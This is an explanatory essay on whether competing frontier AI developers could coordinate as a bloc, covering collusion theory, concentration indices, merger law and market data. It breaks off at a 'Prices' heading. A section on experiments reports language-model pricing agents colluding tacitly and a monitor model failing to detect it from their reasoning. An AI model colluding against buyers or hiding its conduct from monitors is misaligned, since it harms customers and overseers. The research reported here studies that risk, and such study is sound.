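# Coordination among rival frontier AI developers as a form of power concentration

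## What it means for rival AI developers to act as one

Coordination among frontier AI developers means that companies competing to build the most capable AI systems align some of their decisions. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There are only a few, with different owners and managers and competing products. Their independent decisions are much harder to count than the companies themselves. If every developer charges the same price, waits for the others before releasing a new model, or gives a government the same answer, the number of frontier projects can stay at four or five while the number of independent decisions falls towards one.

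Rival AI developers can act as one without merging, without necessarily breaking the law, and in some cases without talking to each other. Some of this coordination may be welcome, such as a shared refusal to release a dangerous model.

### The companies

In December 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), SpaceXAI (Grok; many reports still call the company xAI) and Meta. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance and Tencent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by around 3 percent in performance. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

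The number of rivals depends on where one draws the line. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and contrasts this with the dozens of companies producing competitive models in China. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, uses a looser test. It counts the developers whose models offer the best performance available at a given price, and finds eight, compared with only two three years earlier. It also counts developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding, and their number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. So "four or five" is roughly the number of large American developers, and it leaves out a good deal of competition from smaller developers and from abroad.

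### Merger, collusion and bloc

Frontier AI is an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each must take the others' reactions into account. If OpenAI halves its prices, Google has to decide whether to match the cut, and OpenAI knows this before it acts. A wheat farmer, by contrast, can lower prices slightly without affecting the farm next door. Firms in an oligopoly can compete fiercely or hardly at all. The OECD brief calls the AI market "highly oligopolistic" and attributes this to the high cost of entry, but it also describes strong pressure on the leading companies from a steady stream of better models.

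The simplest way for two rival developers to stop competing is to merge, which puts both companies under one owner and one set of managers. Competition authorities decide whether a deal counts as a merger largely based on whether it gives one company control over another's strategy, and a company can have a lot of influence without having that control. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight deals between leading AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all of them fell outside merger law. The British authority, for example, concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

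Explicit collusion is an agreement to restrict competition that rivals reach by communicating. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives a clear example from Canada, where investigators found evidence that petrol retailers had phoned one another to agree on pump prices and when to raise them. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust (competition) statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition.

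Tacit collusion is restraint that rivals sustain without an agreement because each expects retaliation if it abandons that restraint. Suppose two companies both charge a high price. Either could win customers from the other by cutting its price, but each expects the other to respond with its own cut, leaving both earning less, so neither cuts. This works only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings between a small number of sellers. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, stress that it need not involve any communication, and that the companies' behaviour "may approximate that of a single dominant firm". They distinguish it from a milder effect in very concentrated markets, where prices can exceed the competitive level even though each company is just doing what earns it the most, with no threat of retaliation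 holding it back. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence of collusion, whether tacit or explicit.

Economists and lawyers use the word "tacit" differently, which matters once executives start meeting. Colluding companies first have to settle on a price, divide the gains and work out how to catch cheats, and then they have to keep the arrangement running. According to Green and colleagues, if the companies talk only at the start, an economist would call this explicit collusion, whereas a lawyer would probably call it a tacit agreement, which can still fall under section 1. If the companies communicate at neither stage, economists call it tacit collusion and lawyers call it tacit coordination, and section 1 does not cover it. Courts have never drawn that boundary sharply. The economists' usage is easier to apply to AI. Under it, an arrangement is explicit if executives settle a release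 schedule at a single dinner, even if they never discuss it again.

A bloc is a set of separately owned companies whose decisions on some matter move together, whatever the cause. The term covers more than collusion. The companies might have a secret deal, but they might also fear retaliation, share an investor, follow the same safety standard, or face a government that wants the same thing from each. The cause is central to antitrust law, but it matters less to a customer or citizen, who mainly needs to know whether another company might agree to something that one has refused.

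Similar timing does not by itself show that companies are coordinating. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released new models in the same week of July 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026). Companies would release models close together if they were racing to match each other, as well as if they were following a shared schedule. The releases that week also gave customers more models to choose from.

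### What a concentration index measures

Economists and regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. The recipe, as the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page sets it out, is to square each company's market share in per cent and add up the results:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The index approaches zero in a market with very many small sellers and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. If four companies have 25% each, each contributes 25² = 625, and the total is 2,500. US agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this one already qualifies.

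If two of the four merge, the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, and the index rises by 1,250 points to 3,750 (2,500 + 625 + 625). In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points. If all four merge, the index reaches its maximum of 10,000.

Suppose instead that the four companies stay separate but set every price together. Each still has a 25% share, and the index is still 2,500, the same as when they competed on price, because market shares are the formula's only input. An analyst could enter the four as a single seller with 100% of the market and get 10,000, but only after learning from other evidence that they act as one.

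Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, in this case four. This can be read as the number of independent decision-makers only if the companies decide independently, which is in doubt here.

For frontier AI, even the 2,500 figure is hypothetical, because nobody has good market shares to put into the formula. The OECD brief acknowledges that such data is difficult to obtain. The result would also vary a lot depending on whether one measured usage, capability or revenue. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace through which programmers reach many companies' models. China Daily reported that in the 30 days to early October 2026 the most-used model there was a DeepSeek model, and that models from Z.ai, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi were also in the top ten. An index based on that one platform's traffic would look very different from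 one based on Gul's three-way American contest.

### Prices, pace, politics and government work

The developers might act together on at least four matters, and the evidence differs for each, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are a bloc in general.

Antitrust economists usually think of coordination as rivals aligning their prices and terms. For AI models, these include the price per token (the small unit of text by which developers bill), limits on use, contract clauses, and which customers get the strongest models. The market looks competitive on these so far. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with coordinated pricing, but it doesn't rule it out, since margins can still grow if costs fall faster than prices.

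Developers could also coordinate the pace of development, including when to train a more capable model, how long to test it, and when to release it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. A company that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up or pull further ahead, so proposals for pacing tend to become proposals for coordination.

Rival developers can also coordinate their political positions, such as which bills to support and which candidates to fund, because they may want the same laws even while competing for customers.

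Finally, the companies can coordinate on what they will do for a government, including which uses of their models they will permit. A government refused surveillance work by one developer can use a rival that accepts it, and if all the developers agree to accept, it meets no refusal at all. But if they all agree to refuse, a few private companies hold a veto over an elected government, which is another kind of concentration of power.

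Rival developers can act as a bloc on one of these matters without doing so on the others. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, together with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The signatories had in effect agreed to regulate themselves, but they had not agreed on how fast to develop AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". OpenAI launched a new range of more autonomous products the same day.

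The accord may not have made the companies a bloc, even on regulation. It is a single page with no legal force, and a company can sign it and carry on as before, so the signatures are evidence of a common public position but little evidence of conduct. Still, five companies took that position together, at one table, at a president's request, even though Basu describes their industry as "fractured over safety".

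### Why the number of projects matters

People who study catastrophic risks from AI care about the number of projects because they expect several projects to check one another. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes this argument in considering whether to centralise the development of artificial general intelligence. AGI has no settled definition, but the term usually means an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. A rival developer has the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Rivals also have reason to compete on safety, and they sell their best systems widely because otherwise a competitor will, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful tools. And since a government has limited attention, it will probably be less entangled with each of several projects than with a single one. But several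 projects may race each other and neglect safety. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate.

That comparison leaves out blocs, in which the projects stay separate but act together. A footnote in the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* defines centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader ("western" mostly means American). Yet the benefits of having several projects depend on the projects deciding separately. A rival that has agreed to keep quiet won't expose the others, and a choice of five sellers is worth little if all five offer the same terms. Acting together also changes the drawbacks of having several projects, because companies that slowed down together might escape the race without anyone creating a monopoly.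 Whether rival developers really do check one another is a separate, open question.

Mergers are also unlikely to leave only one developer soon. Forethought accepts that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects but sees no reason why only one must remain. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and each still cover its costs. Antitrust law also makes a monopoly less likely. Both considerations suggest a future with a few large developers, a market in which they could realistically act together.

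Rival AI developers might come to act as one through tacit collusion, shared investors and suppliers, industry bodies and the safety standards they write, agreements on the pace of AI development, lobbying and election spending, and contracts or joint programmes with the US government.

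## How rivals can coordinate without an agreement

Tacit collusion lasts only while each company expects that cutting its price would lose it more money later than it would gain immediately. Economists have worked out how large the later loss must be to deter a price cut, and what makes that loss shrink.

### Catching a cheat

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion as a problem of policing. He assumed that rivals would like to act as a single monopolist and argued that secret price cuts stop them. A company that can undercut the others without their noticing makes more money than one that keeps its prices high, so restraint lasts only where rivals would notice a price cut.

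Rivals usually can't see each other's invoices. They can see customers leaving, but that may happen for reasons other than a rival's secret price cut. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who expects to lose 300 in 1,000 and loses 400 should suspect the die. Similarly, a seller with many customers can tell cheating from bad luck much sooner than a seller with few.

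Stigler predicted that restraint would hold better towards small buyers than towards large ones, who can negotiate in private. A discount given to many small buyers is hard to keep secret. If each customer who gets one has a 1% chance of letting it slip to a rival, the chance that a rival hears of at least one discount is 63% with 100 customers and practically 100% with 1,000. He also predicted that restraint would hold well towards a government that opens sealed bids in public, because every losing bidder can read the winning price. It would be weak where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, because companies there can't detect a rival's secret discounts by watching whether customers stay loyal.

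He acknowledged that his data were limited. Across 17 American industries, profits rose with concentration, but apparently only above an HHI of about 2,500, and only seven of the industries exceeded that level.

Stigler also extended the argument beyond prices, which matters here because AI developers might coordinate on pace or politics instead. To coordinate, rivals need a policy that is clearly best for all of them and a way to see who departs from it. He gave favourable legislation as a case where the best joint policy is clear, and directions of research as one where it is not. On that reasoning, rival developers should find it much easier to reach a common position on a bill than a common research schedule. They can also watch each other's product releases more easily than training runs.

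### The condition for restraint

In 1971 the economist James Friedman gave a precise account of the punishment. In his model companies hold back until somebody cheats, and then they all go back to competing. The threat is credible because once the others are competing, a company can do no better than compete too. Ivaldi and colleagues work through the simplest version, which rests on these assumptions:

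- There are n companies selling an identical product at the same constant unit cost, and any one of them could supply the whole market.
- Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and divide equally among sellers whose prices are the same.
- In each period the companies set prices simultaneously, and everyone sees all the prices before the next period.
- Demand is constant, and no company enters or leaves.
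- Each company cares only about its own profit. All have the same discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a company puts on next period's profit relative to today's.
- There is no known last period. If there were, nothing would deter cheating in it, so there would be nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and restraint would unravel back to the start.
- If anyone undercuts the shared price, every company charges cost from the next period onwards, forever, and makes no profit above the normal return.

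Let π be the total profit per period at the shared price. A company that holds the line gets an equal share of it in every period, which is worth

$$\frac{\pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)}$$

A company that cheats charges a fraction less than the others, takes the whole of π once, and gets nothing afterwards. Holding the line is at least as good if

$$\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)}\ \ge\ \pi \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

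The threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. With four companies, one that cheats gains three extra shares of the profit today and gives up one share in every later period, so coordination lasts only if each company puts a high value on later profits. The size of the profit doesn't affect the threshold, because a richer market raises the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment by the same proportion.

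Taken literally, this condition is very easy to meet. A company that discounts the future at about 10% a year has a quarterly discount factor of 0.976, which would be enough to sustain restraint among 41 companies. It is hard to believe that 41 companies could manage this without talking. The condition only determines whether restraint could survive once it exists. Competing in every period is also a stable outcome in the model, as are many prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which one an industry will settle on.

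### Growth and displacement

Two of the assumptions fit a young technology badly: constant demand, and a fixed set of sellers. Suppose the market grows at a rate g each period, so that next period's profit is (1 + g) times this period's. Suppose also that in each period there is a chance h that a breakthrough displaces the current sellers, so that next period's profit arrives only with probability 1 − h. Ivaldi and colleagues treat these two changes separately. If both apply, a company weighs next period's profit by all three factors multiplied together, and the condition becomes

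$$\delta(1-h)(1+g)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

In an example with invented numbers, four companies each have a discount factor of 0.976 a quarter. With four companies, restraint holds only if the effective discount factor is at least 0.75. If the chance of displacement is 30% a quarter and the market isn't growing, the effective factor is 0.976 × 0.7 = 0.68, and restraint fails. If the market instead grows by 20% a quarter, the effective factor is 0.68 × 1.2 = 0.82, and restraint holds.

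Restraint among the four companies holds only by a narrow margin. With the same growth and displacement, five companies could sustain it but six could not. Restraint among four would also fail if three of them needed two quarters to respond to a price cut by the fourth, because the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.87.

Growth favours restraint here only because the number of sellers is fixed. In practice a growing market attracts new sellers, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that the European Commission and the courts have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion for roughly that reason. They advise separating the two effects, since growth favours restraint where entry is hard but may well undermine it where entry is easy.

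The displacement term also depends on the assumption that cheating does not change anyone's odds of making the breakthrough. Under that assumption, the formula is the same whether an outsider or one of the existing companies makes it. The assumption is plausible for prices, since a discount on today's model has little effect on who builds the next one. It is much less plausible for the pace of development, because a developer that secretly breaks a shared slowdown may improve its own chance of displacing the others. If it succeeds, they may no longer be able to punish it. Restraint on pace should therefore be harder to sustain than restraint on price, even among the same companies.

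### Price wars that nobody caused

Friedman's punishment works smoothly when every company can see every price. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter put Stigler's problem of detecting secret price cuts back into the model by assuming that companies have only noisy information about their rivals' behaviour.

Ivaldi and colleagues present a simple version with two companies, each of which sees only its own price and sales. Occasionally, demand disappears for a period. A company that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has disappeared or its rival has undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had disappeared, its rival could undercut it without being punished. So both companies have to respond to any period of lost sales with a price war long enough to make undercutting unprofitable, then return to the high price. Neither company then undercuts the other, but price wars still start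 whenever demand disappears.

Noise also makes restraint harder to sustain. If u is the chance of a demand collapse in any period, then even with the harshest punishment, a price war that never ends, two companies need

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2(1-u)}$$

The patience threshold is the usual 0.5 if demand never collapses and 0.625 if it collapses one period in five. If demand collapses half the time, no company is patient enough to keep coordinating.

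This result makes collusion harder to recognise from outside. A burst of price cutting does not prove that companies are competing, because it may be the punishment phase of a collusive arrangement. This reasoning could be stretched to treat any price as evidence of collusion, with high prices as the collusion itself and low prices as its enforcement. But in the model, price wars end and profit margins recover, so margins that fall and stay down are poor evidence of collusion.

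### What helps and what hurts

The report by Ivaldi and colleagues was meant to help the European Commission judge mergers, and most of it is a checklist of market features. Each feature matters because it changes the gain from cheating, the loss from punishment, or the chance that rivals notice the cheating.

Coordination is harder with more competitors, both for the reason already derived and because more companies have to arrive at the same idea of the shared price. Low barriers to entry also make it harder, because high prices attract newcomers, and a company that expects newcomers to ruin its profits anyway has little to fear from retaliation. If there is a 50% chance each period that an entrant will drive the price down to cost, the threshold for two companies rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

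Frequent dealings and price changes help rivals coordinate, because cheating can be punished sooner. The US government has made coordination harder by buying vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract more tempting to win and delays the next chance to retaliate. Transparency also helps rivals coordinate, for Stigler's reasons. Figures for each company expose cheating better than industry totals do, but even these are of little use if they arrive late.

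Swings in demand make coordination harder to sustain. A company that undercuts its rivals when demand peaks wins unusually large amounts of business, and they punish it later, when demand is more ordinary. Predictable cycles are worse than random swings, because at the top of a cycle everyone knows that the profits at stake are about to shrink. Innovation also makes coordination harder, because a company that may soon be far ahead, or out of business, has less reason to keep coordinating. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion on price is less of a concern in markets driven by innovation.

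Differences between companies mostly make coordination harder. A company with lower costs gains more by undercutting, and has less to fear from a price war with a rival that can't match its prices. Better quality has much the same effect as lower cost. When production capacities differ, the larger company can capture more business by cheating, and the smaller one has too little spare capacity to punish it. The threshold is 0.67 if one of two companies has half the other's capacity, neither can serve the whole market alone, and their combined capacity exceeds demand. Unequal market shares often accompany these differences, though Ivaldi and colleagues regard the shares themselves as a symptom.

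Product differences in style rather than quality have no clear effect on coordination. Loyal customers are hard to win over, which reduces the gain from cheating but also weakens retaliation. Rivals that compete in several markets can generally coordinate more easily, because a company can answer cheating in one market with a price cut in another.

The checklist has no scoring system, and a single market can have some features that make coordination easier and others that make it harder. Fast growth and fast innovation, for example, have opposite effects but often occur together.

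### The Airtours conditions

European judges turned much the same reasoning into a legal test in 2002. The European Commission had blocked the British package-holiday company Airtours from buying its rival First Choice, on the grounds that the three large operators left in the market would tacitly restrain competition. The EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decision and set out three conditions for predicting that outcome:

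1. The market must be transparent enough for each company to know, sufficiently precisely and quickly, whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
2. There must be a credible threat of retaliation, so that keeping to the policy remains worthwhile over time.
3. Outsiders, meaning present and future competitors as well as customers, must not be able to undo the results.

The first two conditions correspond to Stigler's detection and Friedman's punishment. The third covers new entrants and large customers able to sponsor a new supplier, both of which the basic model leaves out. The conditions are for judging a merger's effects, and they do not make tacit collusion illegal in itself.

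*Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) used the European Commission's merger cases to infer when the Commission expected tacit collusion. It did so rarely, and largely in markets with two companies of similar size. This is evidence of what the Commission believed rather than how often companies actually collude, but the Commission's view was far more cautious than a formula that allows 41 companies to collude.

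### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have recently tested these ideas on language models that act as sellers. In two of the experiments, agents for competing sellers each set a price every round after reading a record of past results. They cannot message each other. Each unit costs $1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92.

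*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) paired two copies of a small open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a pricing game. Each of the 20 runs lasted 300 rounds, with prices starting near the competitive level. Agents told only to maximise long-run profit charged $1.67 on average and captured 44% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. With three agents, the figure was 15%.

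When this model was instructed to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90, close to the monopoly price, but the sellers' profits fell because they were pricing badly. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 captured 20% of the extra profit by default, with a wide margin of error, and none when the instructions ruled out collusion. The GPT-5.4 result weakens the paper's broader claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude whatever their instructions.

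The same researchers found that an agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it is doing. They moved the DeepSeek model's share of the extra profit from 1% to 78% by directly adjusting its internal activity. Another model read the agents' reasoning and put the probability that they were colluding at 32 to 34% throughout.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between AI sellers affect the prices they set. They used a larger DeepSeek model and ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Two agents instructed to be patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled 22% above the competitive price. The mark-up was 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing the language model with a simpler trial-and-error learning program prevented any stable high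 price. A difference in model size had almost no effect. The larger model set a price, the smaller one learned to follow, and the mark-up was 21%.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, and reported mark-ups of 36% for three, 11% for four and 3% for five. They measured all of these against the competitive price for two sellers, but their own demand formula implies a lower competitive price when there are more. Correcting for this gives larger mark-ups:

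| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the price that a monopolist controlling all three products would choose. Four sellers took more than twice as long to settle, and five did not settle within 1,000 rounds. Adding sellers eventually made coordination harder, as Stigler would have expected, but going from two to three did not lower prices. In the other experiment, a third agent removed most of the gain, so the effect of a third seller seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

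"Fragile" is also a relative term. When Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the work with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, mismatched patience again reduced the mark-up, from 57% to 36%, and mismatched information reduced it to 42%. Both were still higher than the mark-up between two identical DeepSeek agents. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had agents choose quantities instead of prices and found severe collusion in half of the runs without outside enforcement. The pairings they tested included models from different providers.

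Some of this may not be collusion in Friedman's sense. Both pricing experiments measure how high prices or profits went, which doesn't establish that fear of retaliation kept them there. In Keppo and colleagues' model, even one seller with no interest in the future makes restraint impossible, yet their mismatched agents still charged 10% above the competitive price. Something other than the threat of punishment must explain at least part of that markup.

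The experiments are limited evidence about companies run by people. They show that sellers can reach high prices without communicating, which some economists had doubted. But in most of these games, the sellers are copies of one model, have identical costs, face no new competitors and choose a single number. Executives at rival AI developers have different costs, investors and beliefs about the technology, and they choose products, release dates and contract terms as well as prices. The results from mismatched pairs suggest that some of these differences should make coordination harder. The experiments would apply more directly if developers let their own models set prices. Keppo and colleagues note that Anthropic has already let Claude set prices in a small shop, and that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

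## Whether the frontier AI market favours coordination

The frontier AI market has few sellers, and they publish their prices, both of which help rivals coordinate. But the technology changes quickly and cheaper competitors are close behind, which makes coordination more difficult. Coordination looks easiest on the terms customers must accept, harder on prices, and hardest on the pace of development.

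### How many sellers there are

The OECD brief's count of developers, which rose from two to eight in three years, depends on its definition of the "economic frontier". Its economists score language models on a weighted index of common benchmarks, then identify the cheapest model at each level of quality each month. A model drops off the frontier when another of the same quality costs less.

A cheap, mediocre model can therefore be on the economic frontier while an excellent one is not. Not all eight developers are capable of building the world's best model. The count of eight is a reasonable guide to how much choice an ordinary customer has, but it overstates how many companies would have to hold back to delay the next generation of models.

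The OECD calculated the rise from two to eight itself, using a method that André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. They found that five or six developers alternated on the frontier, with around ten close behind. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30% of the frontier models every month. This implies that models stay on the frontier for just over three months on average, consistent with the OECD's statement that presence there lasts only a few months.

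The OECD cites Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) for the claim that this turnover affects both large technology companies and specialised AI labs. Their paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, covers usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the top ten models there in December had existed in February.

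Models are replaced much faster than the companies that develop them. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it took usage mainly from older Sonnet models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists the top four developers in November 2024 as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names the same four, with a "maybe" for xAI. The lead has moved among a fairly stable group of companies. Companies are less likely to show restraint when they expect to lose their place in the market altogether, and that risk seems much lower than the turnover of models suggests.

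Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The later figure is equivalent to about five companies of equal size, compared with about two in 2023. The market is still highly concentrated by the current threshold of 1,800, although Du calls it "moderately concentrated" based on an older threshold. The estimate is rough because the datasets Du describes cover prices and training costs rather than sales. Still, four or five leading companies are few enough for tacit collusion to be possible.

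### Entry and the dispute over monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. In symbols, if C is the cost of producing a given quantity,

$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

If frontier AI were a natural monopoly, a bloc would probably not last long, because one developer would eventually take the whole market.

Korinek and Vipra see forces pushing the market toward a small number of developers. Training a model costs a lot and answering each query costs little, so the average cost falls as customers are added. The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, which spreads the training cost over many industries. Spending on computing power for frontier training had been growing about threefold a year, and the more it costs to compete, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support.

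The paper also describes several ways a leader could pull further ahead. Users are slow to switch, and their data helps improve the model, though the paper does not consider this the main source of better quality. More worryingly, a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, and in the extreme case this feedback loop leaves competitors permanently behind.

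Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the market or costs would grow faster, so they did not predict that the market would become a monopoly. They described competition at the time as fierce, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. By November 2024, sixteen labs had overtaken the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had been well ahead of everyone little more than a year earlier.

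Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is neither a natural monopoly nor too concentrated today. They are mainly answering two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, but most of their reasoning also applies to Korinek and Vipra:

- **Training costs are modest next to demand.** Training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion. OpenAI was spending perhaps $5 billion on answering queries, and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.
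- **Catching up is cheap.** The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Each further improvement also takes disproportionately more computing power, so a model slightly behind the best costs far less to train. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, excluding earlier research, and it was much better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million.
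- **User data matters less than it did.** Recent progress has come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems more than a large user base.
- **Customers want different things.** Some prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may pay for both.

The comparison with revenue is the weakest of these points. A single training run is only part of a frontier developer's fixed costs, since the company also has to pay for research and start on a successor model within months. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies are losing money, which they attribute to investment in growth. The argument about catching up is stronger because it explains why one company would struggle to keep the whole market, although a leader whose own models speed up its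 research might still stay ahead.

Although catching up is cheap, Goldstein and Salib accept that only about four companies reach the very top. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers offering closed models, which customers can use but not download, stayed at ten from April to December 2025. By that December, 75 developers were offering open models. A newcomer with enough money can still reach the top three, as xAI did within 17 months of its founding. But the sums involved have grown. The OECD brief reports that the five largest US technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025.

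A market without a monopoly can still contain a bloc of firms that act together. Goldstein and Salib suggest that an oligopoly of four profitable leaders could be an excellent outcome, since the profits would reward innovation and followers would soon compete them away. That defence works for prices, because a follower can undercut an expensive model, but a follower can't stop the four leaders from taking the same position on a law.

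### What rivals can see, and how fast they can respond

Developers publish what they charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model writes (output). OpenRouter shows hundreds of these prices in one place. Cloud companies that resell a closed model charge almost exactly what its developer does, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to their contracts, so a rival rarely has to search for a cheaper outlet. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the prices that the two companies announced in the summer of 2026:

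| Model | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 30 June | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 26 June | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after a cut | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 |

List prices leave out private discounts for large customers and don't show what it costs to finish a task. The OECD brief notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier products, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls. A developer could therefore change its real price considerably without changing its list price.

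Developers can respond very quickly to their rivals. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026. Retaliation is much quicker on price than on technology, because a developer can match a price just by announcing it, while matching a new capability can take months.

### Growth, innovation and customers

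Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that business spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, or about 55% a quarter. If profits grew at that rate, four companies with a quarterly discount factor of 0.976 could sustain restraint even with a 50% chance of displacement every quarter. This calculation makes coordination look far too easy, because spending is not profit, no market grows that fast for long, and growth on this scale attracts newcomers.

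Innovation works against coordination, though perhaps less strongly than it once did. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each held the top position for roughly a year. Since April 2024 the lead has changed more often, and mostly by smaller margins. A company has less to gain from abandoning a shared restraint if it expects to get only slightly ahead of its rivals.

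The companies also differ in ways that should make coordination harder. Google designs its own AI chips. Meta gave its models away for years because it earns its money from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to theirs. Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition between start-ups and large companies may offer some protection against tacit coordination, because the two groups plan over different time horizons.

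Some of these differences are narrowing. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reported that Meta had launched its first paid AI plans, starting at $7.99 a month. Google had charged the same for its entry-level plan until that week, when it cut the price to $4.99. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public, and according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026), both need to show investors that their businesses are sustainable. That gives them a shared interest in higher margins, but also a reason to take customers from each other.

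Customers put less pressure on prices than one might expect. In the Azure data, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those using several did over 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut raises usage by only slightly more than 1% in the short run, even when several companies sell access to the same model. A company that undercut its rivals would therefore barely increase its revenue, rather than win the whole market as in the basic theory, so it has less reason to cut prices. But its rivals' price cuts would also do it less damage, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

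### Prices

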